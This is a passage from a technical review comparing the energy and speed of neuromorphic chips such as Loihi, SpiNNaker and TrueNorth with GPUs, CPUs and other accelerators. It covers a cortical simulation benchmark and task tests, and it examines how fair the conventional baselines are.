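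Low-energy operations are also of little use if an algorithm fits the chip badly. Davies and colleagues describe a test of the locally competitive algorithm, in which neurons suppress one another until a small set of them represents the input. On a problem of the same size, TrueNorth drew about the same power as Loihi but took a million to ten million times longer to reach a solution, so it used more energy by about the same factor. The published energies per event for the two chips differ by only about 10%. Davies and colleagues, who work for Loihi's maker, attribute the delay to the workarounds needed to express the algorithm with TrueNorth's restricted features.

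## One cortical model run on many machines

Energy per synaptic event is hard to compare across chips that run different networks. Computational neuroscientists have avoided much of this problem by running the same model of a small piece of cortex on CPUs, GPUs, SpiNNaker and several other machines. The neurons and connections are the same each time and the activity is statistically similar, so this is the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison of spiking and conventional hardware.

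### The model and its accuracy checks

Potjans and Diesmann published the model in 2014. It represents the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has 77,169 neurons with an average of 3,880 outgoing synapses each, or about 300 million synapses in all. The neurons form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. A spike from an excitatory neuron pushes its targets towards their firing thresholds, and a spike from an inhibitory neuron pushes its targets away from theirs.

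All the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. An arriving spike adds to an input current that fades over time, and this current changes the membrane potential. Every synapse has its own weight and delay. The delays average 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory synapses and half that for inhibitory ones. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A constant current or a stream of random spikes represents input from the rest of the brain.

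Experiments on rats and cats provided the probability that a neuron in one population connects to a neuron in another. Within those probabilities the wiring is random, so a machine can't reduce its communication by placing connected neurons close together. The model also has the full biological number of synapses per neuron. Earlier models had fewer, which left doubt about whether their activity was realistic. Senk and colleagues point out that larger models are less densely connected, so a machine that can run this one can handle the hardest case for connection density.

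The activity is too irregular for researchers to compare individual spikes between machines, so they compare the distribution of firing rates, the regularity of the intervals between each neuron's spikes, and the correlations between neurons. The reference data come from NEST, an established simulator for ordinary CPUs. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating at least 15 minutes of biological time for this check, because short runs don't show the correlations specific to the model.

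These checks are weaker than they look. Replacing every weight in a population with the population's average leaves the correlations unchanged, and a mathematical theory can predict the average activity and its fluctuations without simulating any individual neurons. A machine could therefore pass while doing less work than its competitors. One system, CsNN, regenerates its connections from random seeds whenever it needs them, which saves a lot of memory. This is legitimate for a fixed network, but a network that learns has to store a separate, changeable weight for each synapse. SpiNNaker's real-time runs discarded spikes that arrived too fast to process, losing between 0.8 and 3% of all synaptic events. The run with the smaller loss still matched NEST's statistics well.

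### Speed, energy and power

The benchmark produces two numbers for each machine. One is the real-time factor, the wall-clock time divided by the biological time simulated, so a machine with a factor of 0.1 runs ten times faster than the brain tissue it models. The other is the energy per synaptic event, with the events now counted population by population:

energy per event = E / (T × Σ N·K·ν)

E is again the energy of the run, and T is the biological time simulated. The sum runs over the eight populations, each with N neurons, K outgoing synapses per neuron and a firing rate of ν. In ten seconds of biological time, the network produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

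The wall-socket measurement covers only the time when the simulation is advancing. It excludes building the network, which can take much longer than a short run. On the fastest machine in the table below, building the main lookup table takes over two minutes, while simulating ten seconds of model time takes less than half a second.

Senk and colleagues collected some of the results in the table, and the more recent ones come from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. Several of the machines use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The Graphcore IPU is a commercial AI accelerator with many cores, each with its own memory.

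| Machine | Year | Process node | Real-time factor | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon servers (3) | 2018 | 22 nm | 4.6 | 5.8 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 130 nm | 20 | 4.4 µJ |
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 12 nm | 1.8 | 0.47 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 130 nm | 1.0 | 0.60 µJ |
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU | 2021 | 12 nm | 1.06 | 0.25 µJ |
| AMD EPYC server (1) | 2022 | 7 nm | 0.67 | 0.33 µJ |
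| CsNN, 345 FPGAs | 2022 | 28 nm | 0.25 | 0.28 µJ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 5 nm | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 28 nm | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ |
| Intel Agilex 7 FPGA (1) | 2024 | 10 nm | 0.79 | 0.009 µJ (FPGA fabric only) |
| Graphcore IPUs (4) | 2026 | 7 nm | 0.044 | 0.013 µJ (chips only) |

The last two energy figures cover less than the rest. The 0.009 µJ for the single FPGA covers only its configurable circuitry, and the same entry also gives 0.021 µJ. The V100's figure is partly an estimate, because the researchers had no physical access to the machine and worked out its power from measurements on another computer. Other accounts put the 2018 SpiNNaker run at 5.9 µJ. Senk and colleagues may list it lower because they count only the energy used while the simulation advances.

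Converting energy per event into watts makes the figures easier to picture. The model produces about 0.96 billion events per second of biological time, so

average power = energy per event × 0.96 billion / real-time factor

In 2019, SpiNNaker used 0.601 µJ × 0.96 billion, or 577 joules, per second of model time. It ran in real time, so it drew about 580 watts. The computer with the RTX 4090 used 0.074 µJ × 0.96 billion, or 71 joules, per second of model time. It simulated each of those seconds in 0.272 seconds, so it drew about 260 watts. It therefore drew less than half as much power as SpiNNaker and finished in about a quarter of the time, so it used about an eighth of the energy.

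The metered power in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* averaged 549 watts. This is lower than the calculated figure because the SpiNNaker team divided the energy by the 9.135 billion events their machine processed, leaving out the ones it lost.

### How GPUs overtook SpiNNaker

SpiNNaker's improvement between 2018 and 2019 came from software that handled incoming spikes more efficiently. In the earlier version, each core simulated up to 80 neurons and handled every spike sent to them. On average, only about 25 of the model's neurons fire in each 0.1-millisecond step, but the number varies sharply, and some cores also received more than 300 packets of background input per step. To ensure every core finished, researchers gave each step 2 milliseconds, 20 times the time it simulated.

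In the 2019 version, one core updated 64 neurons, while separate cores processed their excitatory and inhibitory input and passed on the totals through shared memory. Each core then had fewer spikes to handle, and the machine ran in real time. By the formula above, its power rose from about 210 to 580 watts, partly because it had twice as many boards. But it ran 20 times faster, so the energy per event fell about sevenfold.

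Even then, most of the energy went into keeping the machine switched on. It drew 411 watts with its 12 boards idle, about three-quarters of what it drew with the model running. The model fitted on 6.6 boards, but the software allocated boards only in square blocks, so the rest were left on unused. Switching off five of them would have saved about 140 watts and reduced the energy to roughly 0.45 µJ per event. Counting only the extra power drawn during the simulation gives 0.15 µJ per event, still twice the RTX 4090's total at the wall socket.

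SpiNNaker never used less energy than the GPUs. The V100 already used just 0.47 µJ per event in 2018. In the same study, a small Nvidia board called the Jetson TX2 used 0.3 µJ, though it ran 25 times slower than real time. GPUs then improved about sixfold by 2023, through better chips and simulation software. CPUs also improved greatly, and by 2022 a single AMD server was faster and more efficient than the 2019 SpiNNaker machine.

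When Senk and colleagues plotted speed against energy, the results lined up mainly by year of publication, rather than by whether the machine was spiking or conventional. Both measures improved about a hundredfold between 2018 and 2023. This suggests that steady investment in hardware and software mattered more than an architecture designed for spikes. That is a serious problem for the idea that the brain's style of computing is inherently efficient, because this workload should suit spiking hardware better than almost any other.

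### Would SpiNNaker win on a modern process?

SpiNNaker's 130-nanometre process is several generations older than those of its competitors, so Senk and colleagues ask how it would perform if it were made with newer technology. They find that the real-time factor on CPUs and GPUs has fallen roughly with the square of the process node. Their explanation is that halving the node fits four times as many transistors into the same area. If the chip draws the same power and the software can use all the transistors, the model runs four times faster and uses a quarter of the energy.

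Applying this rule to SpiNNaker puts it ahead of all recent CPUs and GPUs. Moving from 130 to 5 nanometres would reduce both its real-time factor and its energy per event by a factor of (130/5)², or 676. The real-time factor would fall to about 0.0015 and the energy to 0.9 nJ per event, compared with 0.27 and 74 nJ for the RTX 4090.

The weakest assumption is that power stays constant as transistors are added. This assumption, known as Dennard scaling, has held less and less well below 65 nanometres, as Senk and colleagues acknowledge. In Lee and Bruck's figures, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell by a factor of 2.8 between 45 and 7 nanometres, while the square rule would predict 41. If SpiNNaker followed the square rule down to 45 nanometres and then improved only as fast as this arithmetic, it would reach about 25 nJ per event at 7 nanometres. Its lead over the RTX 4090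 would then be threefold instead of 80-fold. Even this may overestimate the lead, since SpiNNaker fetches its synapses from memory outside its cores, and the energy of reading standard off-chip memory has barely changed.

Communication is another obstacle to the projected speed. The shortest delays in the model last a single time step, so the machine has to exchange spikes at every step. At a real-time factor of 0.0015, each step would last 0.15 microseconds. On the existing machine, a packet takes 0.5 microseconds to pass through one router and another 0.9 to cross between boards. A modern version would have faster links and need fewer chips, but these delays would not automatically shrink with the square of the process node. The projection also compares a machine that spread the model over 318 chips with computers that used a single GPU, so it is a poor measure of speed per chip.

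Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2's 22-nanometre process and new design to improve energy efficiency roughly tenfold, while the square rule alone would predict a 35-fold gain. A tenfold gain would bring SpiNNaker2 to 60 nJ per event, slightly better than the RTX 4090, even though SpiNNaker2 uses a much older process. This is still a forecast, as the 2026 comparison includes no SpiNNaker2 result for this model.

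SpiNNaker needs only an eightfold improvement in energy efficiency to match the RTX 4090, and 25 years of progress in manufacturing would probably provide more than that. The design would therefore likely beat GPUs of the same generation on energy, but by a small factor rather than a factor of hundreds.

Measured results from other machines also support the case for specialised hardware. The neuroAIx cluster, built from 28-nanometre FPGAs, used about a third less energy per event than the 5-nanometre RTX 4090 and ran more than five times faster, even though being reconfigurable usually makes FPGAs considerably less efficient. The analog BrainScaleS wafer, built on a 180-nanometre process, did better still, using less than 12 nJ per event at 10,000 times real time. But it ran a reduced version of the model, because the wafer has 43 million synapses and the full network needs about 300 million.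 Senk and colleagues therefore left it out of their main comparison.

### Why TrueNorth and Loihi are missing

TrueNorth and Loihi have some of the lowest published energies per synaptic event, but neither appears in the table because the cortical model does not fit their restrictions on weights, delays and neuron behaviour. According to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), TrueNorth effectively allows 256 inputs per neuron, but the model needs 3,880 on average. TrueNorth's delays also come in whole milliseconds, which is too coarse for a model in which many signals arrive in less than one millisecond.

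Low-precision weights are probably the smallest of these obstacles, because the model's statistics barely depend on individual weights. The number of connections is much harder to work around, since BrainScaleS-2, the newer analog system, has 131,072 synapses per chip and the full model would need more than 2,000 chips.

Without results for these chips, the evidence has a large gap, because energy figures from favourable tests can change greatly on this benchmark. SpiNNaker's usual figure is 20 nJ per event, but on the cortical model it used 220 times as much in 2018 and 30 times as much, 601 nJ, in 2019. If TrueNorth's 26 pJ also rose 30-fold, it would be 0.8 nJ, still far lower than the figure for any machine in the table. It would have to rise 500-fold to match the Graphcore chips. That is possible for a machine with many of its circuits idle, so the benchmark neither confirms nor rules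 out a large advantage for fixed spiking circuits.

Loihi 2 could probably run something close to the model. Wang and colleagues used 12 of the chips to simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. They merged synapses that linked the same two neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. At the same space per connection, the cortical model's 300 million synapses would need about 240 chips. The model might need fewer, because the fly's wiring is very uneven. Most of the fly's neurons have modest numbers of connections, but one has 10,356 inputs, and such neurons are hard to fit into a single core's small memory.

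To make the fly model fit, Wang and colleagues also had to use whole-number arithmetic and limit the largest weights. They checked the result by stimulating about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and comparing the activity of downstream neurons with that in other simulations. Loihi 2 ran the network orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware, and its advantage grew as activity became sparser. This is good evidence that spiking chips can now handle realistic wiring, but it doesn't show how they would compare with the GPU programs in the table, which researchers spent years tuning for a single model.

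### A worm's nervous system on one chip

The choice of baseline matters even more in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, which models the 302-neuron nervous system of a millimetre-long worm. The model contains 3,119 synapses and fits easily on one Loihi 2 chip. Loihi 2 took 0.026 seconds to simulate 0.3 seconds of activity, divided into 15,000 steps, while a Jetson AGX Orin running the widely used simulator NEURON took 31 seconds. This comparison is the source of the 1,211-fold speed advantage described earlier.

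Most of this difference probably comes from overhead on the Jetson. The smallest version of the model has only two unconnected neurons, yet it took 12.5 seconds to run, or 0.83 milliseconds per step. An RTX 4090 takes about 0.027 milliseconds per step for the entire cortical model of 77,169 neurons. The Jetson is much less powerful, but two neurons should not keep any GPU busy. Most of the time must have gone into starting and coordinating each step, and better software could reduce that overhead considerably.

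The simulated worm also had very little neural activity. Only the two touch-sensitive neurons that researchers stimulated fired, at around 63 spikes per second. If these neurons have an average number of connections, the full run contained roughly 400 synaptic events. Loihi 2 used 13 millijoules, or more than 30 µJ per event, which is higher than for any machine in the cortical table. Energy per event is a poor measure for a network with so little activity, because static power accounts for most of the energy used.

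The energy comparison disadvantages Loihi 2 in one respect, because the researchers subtracted the Jetson's idle power but not Loihi's. Spike times on the two machines were much closer to each other than to random spikes at the same rate, but the membrane potentials agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.43 in the full model. The experiment shows that Loihi 2 runs very small networks quickly and at low power, but it is much weaker evidence than the cortical benchmark about the efficiency of spiking hardware in general.

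### Local memory without spiking circuits

The fastest machine in the cortical table is a set of four Graphcore IPUs, chips built for conventional machine learning, with no circuits designed for spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* reports that they ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time. Together they have 5,888 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of its own memory. Each synapse takes seven bytes (four for its weight, two for its target and one for its delay), so the whole network fits on the chips.

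In each step, the cores first update their neurons and list the ones that have fired. They then send these lists to the cores that hold the relevant synapses. The software arranges the cores in a grid so that each core receives spikes from only one group of neurons and looks up synapses for only one group of targets. Finally, the cores add up the weights for each target neuron. Delivering spikes to synapses takes the most time, and updating neurons takes the least.

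Spike delivery is slow on conventional hardware because the synapses of a firing neuron are scattered across memory, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data. An IPU core can read any part of its own memory in six clock cycles. The distance between cores also affects speed. Spreading the model over eight IPUs instead of four reduced the speed to 15.6 times real time, because the extra communication took more time than the additional cores saved.

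The IPUs' 13 nJ per event covers only the chips, while the RTX 4090's 74 nJ covers a whole computer. By the power formula above, the four IPUs drew about 290 watts. The host computer and other equipment would have to draw another 1,300 watts for the IPU system to use as much energy per event as the GPU system. A host server normally adds a few hundred watts, so the IPUs are probably more efficient even when the whole system is included, despite their slightly older manufacturing process.

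These results help to separate the effects of the three features that neuromorphic chips borrow from the brain. Sparse signals, one of those features, greatly reduce the work of running this model. A neuron fires about 3.2 times per second, and each second has 10,000 steps, so only about one neuron in 3,000 fires in any one step. A program that multiplied every weight by its input at every step would do about 3,000 times as much synaptic work as necessary. Avoiding that work doesn't require spiking circuits, since simulators on CPUs, GPUs and IPUs also look up synapses only for the neurons that have fired.

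Circuits that compute only when a spike arrives would save less in this model than in a network with fewer connections or less activity, like the fly's. Each neuron receives about 12,400 spikes per second, or 1.2 per step. If they arrived at random, a neuron would have new input in about seven steps out of ten, so its circuit could be idle in only about three.

That leaves local memory as the borrowed feature that best explains the IPU's lead over GPUs, though the evidence is only suggestive because the two machines also differ in software and many design details. The neuroAIx cluster reaches a similar speed in another way. It keeps its synapses in memory outside the FPGAs, but fetches them before they are needed and uses dedicated circuits to route spikes quickly between chips. Its energy per event is 3.6 times higher than the IPUs', partly because of this external memory and partly because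 the measurement covers whole boards. Local memory also limits model size, since each IPU holds only about 0.9 gigabytes. The next larger benchmark models have at least ten times as many neurons, so they are difficult to fit without far more chips.

A more radical approach is to compute inside the memory. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), published in *Science*, describes a 40-nanometre chip that does this. A memristor can store a value, such as a network's weight, as its electrical conductance. Applying a voltage across an array of memristors produces currents that carry out multiplications and additions where the weights are stored. The chip also uses the gradual, predictable drift in conductance after programming, which memory designers usually treat as a defect.

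The paper reports that the system was 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU. It was also 4 to 36 times faster than other specialised hardware for the same kind of calculation, and used 12 to 25 times less power. The chip ran a neural dynamical system, which combines a neural network with equations for continuous change, to reconstruct the shape of the brain's folded surface. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that this took less than half a second. The chip did not simulate a brain, although Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) presents the result as a match for one.

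The comparison with the A100 combines hardware measurements with simulations, and it covers speed, not energy. It also does not involve spikes or synaptic events, so the result does not belong in the cortical table. It does add to the evidence that bringing memory and computation together can help on a conventional, non-spiking task.

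## Task tests against GPUs and CPUs

A chip can simulate neurons efficiently and still be a poor choice for recognising speech or solving an equation. Task tests compare the energy and time that different machines need to produce an equally good answer. Most published tests involve Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2, and the people who ran them often worked for Intel or for a company that writes software for the chips.

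### Keyword spotting

Keyword spotting means listening to a stream of audio for one phrase, as a phone does for "Hey Siri". For *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2018), Blouw, Choo and colleagues trained a small network to detect the word "aloha". Every 10 milliseconds, the network receives 390 numbers that describe the recent sound. Two layers of 256 units turn these into probabilities for 29 characters, and the sequence of likely characters shows whether someone said the keyword. One pass through the network, called an inference, takes about 173,000 MACs.

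Four conventional devices ran an ordinary version of the network, and Loihi ran a spiking version with the same structure. The batch size was 1 throughout, and the energy figures exclude idle power.

| Device | Inferences per second | Energy per inference | Ratio to Loihi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quadro K4000 GPU | 770 | 29.8 mJ | 110 |
| Intel Xeon CPU | 1,814 | 6.3 mJ | 23 |
| Nvidia Jetson TX1 | 419 | 5.6 mJ | 21 |
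| Movidius stick, a USB accelerator | 300 | 1.5 mJ | 5.6 |
| Loihi | 296 | 0.27 mJ | 1 |

The two networks were almost equally accurate. The spiking network detected 93.8% of the keywords and the ordinary one 92.7%, a difference of one recording out of 96. *Realizing the promise of spiking neuromorphic hardware* (Davies, 2019) lists 90.6% for the spiking network, which would be two recordings fewer than the ordinary one. The test set is too small to show which network is more accurate.

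The GPU's poor result must come mostly from the fixed work of starting each small job and moving its data, not from arithmetic. At 770 inferences per second, it performed about 133 million MACs per second, a trivial load for a GPU, and used about 170 nJ per MAC. An H100 at its peak rate uses roughly 1.4 pJ per MAC, or 100,000 times less. The K4000 is a much older chip, but its age can't explain most of that difference.

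Loihi's measured power also included overhead. Blouw and colleagues attributed 81 milliwatts to running the network, but about 70 of those probably came from ordinary processors on the chip that stay active after the first run. The neurons and spikes may have needed only about 11. Loihi's real advantage over the Movidius stick could therefore be more than 5.6-fold, although some of the stick's energy also went into its USB connection.

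### What batching does to the GPU

In the keyword test, large enough batches reduced the energy use of general-purpose processors to a level comparable with that of the low-power devices. A company searching stored recordings can use large batches, but a voice assistant can't, because it has to respond to each frame of sound as it arrives.

Davies also gives figures for recognising handwritten digits that the network receives one pixel at a time. This requires a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so retains information about earlier pixels.

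| Machine | Batch size | Energy per digit | Delay | Digits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi | 1 | 2.68 mJ | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| Nvidia P100 GPU | 1 | 3,480 mJ | 94.9 ms | 11 |
| Nvidia P100 GPU | 64 | 171 mJ | 148 ms | 435 |

Batching cut Loihi's energy advantage from about 1,300-fold to 64-fold and put the GPU far ahead in digits per second. Fitting the m + k/b model of batching to the two GPU results gives a fixed energy k of about 3,360 mJ and an added energy m of about 120 mJ per digit. By this rough estimate, the GPU program would still use about 44 times as much energy per digit as Loihi even with enormous batches. Two measurements can't establish the curve, but they suggest that batching alone wouldn't eliminate Loihi's energy advantage.

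However, the spiking network made about four times as many mistakes as a conventional recurrent network of about the same size, with 94.1% accuracy compared to 98.5%.

### The energy-delay product and Intel's survey

Davies and colleagues combine energy and speed in a single measure, the energy-delay product (EDP):

EDP = energy per answer × time per answer

Engineers can usually save energy by running a chip more slowly, but the EDP also takes the added delay into account. In the keyword test, Loihi used 23 times less energy than the Xeon CPU but took six times longer, so its EDP was only about four times better. One drawback of the measure is that it improves with speed that may not be needed. Keyword spotting requires 100 inferences per second, and every device in the test exceeded that. Another drawback is that it produces large ratios, because a chip that is ten times better on both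 energy and speed has an EDP 100 times better.

In a 2021 survey of results from across the Loihi research community, Davies and colleagues conclude that ordinary feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, gain little or nothing from Loihi. Engineers made most of those networks by converting conventional ones to use spikes, with each unit's output represented as a firing rate. Expressing a rate takes time, because a neuron that can fire at most once per time step needs 15 steps to distinguish 16 levels of output and 255 to distinguish 256.

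The converted networks performed tasks such as classifying images and outlining cells in microscope pictures. Loihi used less energy than the conventional hardware on almost all of these tasks, up to 100 times less. Small networks ran about as fast on Loihi as on the conventional hardware, but large ones took so much longer that their EDP was worse. Deeper networks need more time steps to reach full accuracy. They also spread over several chips, and spikes pile up because the links between Loihi chips have about a thirtieth of the bandwidth of those within a chip.

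Researchers got better results by training spiking networks directly, which lets the networks use the timing of individual spikes and so send fewer of them. A directly trained network for robot navigation ran about as fast on Loihi as on a small GPU, with an EDP 83 times lower. For the pixel-by-pixel digits, Loihi's EDP advantage in the survey was 60,000-fold with a batch size of 1 and 37-fold with larger batches. The earlier measurements in the table above give 5,700-fold and 440-fold. The results differ considerably, but batching removes more than 90% of the advantage in both sets of tests.

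Robot control suits Loihi because sensor readings arrive continuously and the controller has to respond to each one. In one test, a controller for a robot arm adapted to changes such as increased friction. The CPU used 4.6 times as much power as Loihi, with a similar delay. The GPU used 43 times as much power and was 42% slower. The saving over the CPU is far smaller than the survey's headline figures, but it may be more typical of what an engineer would gain in practice.

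Some of the survey's results are about algorithms more than hardware. A network modelled on the brain's smell circuits learned ten chemicals from one example each and then identified noisy samples with 92% accuracy. A conventional deep network needed 3,000 examples per chemical to match it, and with 6,000 it was four percentage points more accurate. The smell algorithm would need just as few examples on an ordinary processor. Davies and colleagues accept that such a processor could run it, though they expect it to do so inefficiently.

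### Search and constraint problems

The survey's most impressive ratios come from problems few people would consider neural. One is filling in a Latin square, a grid in which no number repeats in any row or column. On Loihi, a group of neurons represents each cell, with one neuron for each possible number. Neurons that represent conflicting choices inhibit one another, and random noise keeps the network from getting stuck in a bad arrangement. For a 20-by-20 grid, Loihi used about 2,800 times less energy than a CPU and was 44 times faster, so its EDP was about 122,000 times lower.

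The CPU ran CBC, a respected open-source program for general optimisation problems. This is a reasonable test of one general method against another, but a poor test of the best way to fill in a Latin square. If the grid starts empty, a short program can write the numbers in order in the first row and shift them one place further in each later row.

Loihi also finds shortest routes through networks of up to a million points. Each point is represented by one or more neurons, and the length of each connection by a delay. A spike at the destination sets off a wave of spikes through the network, and the first to reach the start has travelled the shortest route. In 1,651 searches, Loihi was over 100 times faster than a CPU on all but the smallest networks. But loading a million-point network can take hours, and the comparison leaves out the time to read the route off the chip. The CPU program was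 also written in Python, with a search routine added to a general-purpose library. Python is often tens of times slower than compiled code, so a better program might remove much of Loihi's speed advantage.

Loihi faced stronger conventional competitors in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored items most similar to a query. A system of 768 Loihi chips searched up to a million items in about 3 milliseconds per query, with accuracy comparable to that of the best conventional methods. Davies and colleagues report an EDP 685 times better than that of a CPU that compares the query with every item. They acknowledge that some conventional algorithm beats Loihi on each single measure, and that Loihi's strength is its combined performance across them. The power figure of 10.8 watts covers only the extra power drawn during searches, while the whole system typically draws up to 300 watts.

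### Was the CPU a fair baseline for LASSO?

The largest claim in the survey concerns LASSO, a standard method in statistics that explains data with as few features as possible. Given an input x, such as an image, and a dictionary D of features, it looks for the coefficients z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the chosen features reconstruct the image. The second adds up the sizes of all the coefficients, so a larger λ forces more of them to zero.

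Loihi solves this with the locally competitive algorithm, the method that ran so slowly on TrueNorth. Each neuron represents one feature and has an internal state u that changes at every step:

u ← (1 − τ)·u + τ·(b − inhibition)

Here b measures how well the feature matches the image, and τ sets how fast the state changes. A neuron becomes active when its state passes the threshold λ, and then inhibits other neurons in proportion to how much their features overlap with its own. If two features match the same edge, the neuron with the better match suppresses the other. The network settles into a state with few active neurons, and their activity gives the solution. This suits Loihi well because most neurons are silent most of the time and each one uses only local information.

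Davies and colleagues compared Loihi with an Intel Core i7 CPU running FISTA, which they call the leading conventional algorithm. On small problems, Loihi was 10 to 100 times better in both time and energy. On the largest problems the CPU attempted, with about 100,000 unknowns, Loihi was up to 100,000 times faster and used up to a million times less energy. Multiplied together, these figures would make the energy-delay product (EDP) up to 100 billion times better.

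The test favours Loihi in two ways. It stops within about 1% of the best possible solution, which is good enough for many purposes, but FISTA can get much closer if it runs for longer. More importantly, the large problems are convolutional, meaning that the same small features repeat across the image, and the CPU program did not take advantage of this. For example, 180 features of 8 by 8 pixels contain only 11,520 numbers. If they are placed every four pixels across a 76-by-76-pixel image and written out as one matrix, with a column for every feature at every position, the matrix has about 337 million numbers, of which 99% are zero.

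In his 2019 slides, Davies notes that the comparison may be unfair to the CPU for this reason. According to the survey, memory was not what slowed FISTA down, and sharing features would have made little difference. That supports the comparison with this particular program, but it doesn't show how fast a program designed for convolution would be.

*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) provides a much better check. It compares the same convolutional algorithm on Loihi 2 and on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with 1,000 steps per image. The table shows the least and most favourable image settings for Loihi 2 among those the paper lists, each with a small and a large λ. The energy figures again exclude idle power.

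| Setting | λ | Loihi 2 time | GPU time | Loihi 2 energy | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 features at every pixel, small image | 0.15 | 5,550 ms | 101 ms | 3.46 J | 15.1 J |
| 5×5 features at every pixel, small image | 1.5 | 3,862 ms | 102 ms | 2.00 J | 15.5 J |
| 3×3 features at every second pixel, full image | 0.15 | 205 ms | 100 ms | 0.50 J | 23.1 J |
| 3×3 features at every second pixel, full image | 1.5 | 191 ms | 103 ms | 0.30 J | 26.5 J |

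The GPU was always faster, by a factor of 2 to 55, and Loihi 2 always used less energy, by a factor of 4 to 89. The EDP results ranged from about 13 times better on the GPU to about 48 times better on Loihi 2. Loihi 2 therefore has an advantage on some problems, but it is far below a factor of 100 billion. The most obvious explanation for the drop from 100 billion is that these tests ran a better program on better conventional hardware. The weak CPU baseline doesn't explain all of it, though, because the tests also differ in problem size, stopping rule and chip generation.

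Overlap between features explains much of the variation. With 5×5 features at every pixel, a neuron competes with neurons at 81 positions, including its own. With 3×3 features at every second pixel, it competes with neurons at only nine, so each change in activity causes far fewer synaptic events.

In the same experiment, raising λ from 0.15 to 1.5 silenced more neurons and reduced Loihi 2's energy use by 26 to 53% across the settings listed. The GPU's energy use changed by at most 15%, and sometimes rose. Loihi 2 therefore saves energy when neurons are silent, as its designers intended, but within this range sparsity reduces its energy use by a factor of about two at most.

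Even this GPU baseline could probably have been better. The time it took barely changed with image size, which suggests that fixed overhead took up much of each step and that the GPU could have handled several images at once in little extra time. Loihi 2's limited numerical precision often made its reconstructions worse, especially at small λ, and features larger than 5×5 ran too unreliably to include.

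### A sequence generator on SpiNNaker2

Similar overheads affect a more recent test. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) built a spiking network that could produce rhythmic movements in a robot. Its main neurons form a ring in which only one is active at a time. Two helper groups move activity around the ring in either direction, and a fourth group controls the size of the movement. The network ran on a single SpiNNaker2 chip, and in the comparison shown in the paper, its spikes exactly matched those of a software simulation.

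| Machine | Time per step | Energy for 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | 5–12 µs | 0.3–0.8 mJ |
| Intel Core i5 CPU | 1.1–2.4 ms | 2.1–2.6 J |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 GPU | 2.4 ms | 15–18 J |

The result reversed when loading was included, because preparing the chip, transferring the network and reading back the results took 10 to 100 times more energy on SpiNNaker2 than the equivalent work on the CPU and GPU. Loading energy matters little for a robot that loads its controller once and runs it all day, but it dominates in a run of 150 steps, which lasts less than 2 milliseconds on the chip. The 0.3 to 0.8 mJ figure is also an estimate. Nourse and Quinn measured the energy of the whole session and assigned a share to the run based on its length, which assumes that the chip draws the same power while loading as while computing.

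The GPU and CPU baselines are weak. The ring had between 4 and 512 neurons, yet the GPU took about 2.4 milliseconds per step at every size. The 3.4-gigahertz CPU needed at least 1.1 milliseconds, or 3.7 million clock cycles, even though the smallest network has only about 16 neurons. Nearly all of that time must have gone into the general-purpose machine-learning software that ran the simulation. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not optimise the programs for each machine, but expect SpiNNaker2's relative advantage to persist. Its energy advantage may well persist, since the chip draws well under a watt, but a compiled program could greatly reduce the thousandfold ratios.

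### Language models on Loihi 2

Language models are a harder test because they are large and GPUs run them well. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model with 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, to the chip. The model had already been designed without two common features that suit Loihi 2 badly. All its large weight matrices contain only −1, 0 and +1, times a common scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying. The model also carries forward a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer, the usual kind of language model, looks back over all the earlier text for each new token. It uses Loihi 2's local memory and event-driven messages, but its neurons send whole numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes.

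The baselines include the same model on an H100 and a 500-million-parameter Qwen transformer on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer. All machines processed one sequence at a time. The first pair of columns is for generating text at a sequence length of 500 tokens, and the second pair is for reading a prompt of 16,000 tokens.

| Machine and model | Generating: tokens/s | Generating: mJ per token | Reading: tokens/s | Reading: mJ per token |
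|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen | 13.4 | 791 | 3,617 | 5.3 |
| H100, adapted model | 13.4 | 10,100 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| H100, transformer of equal size | 22.4 | 5,500 | 60,500 | 3.8 |

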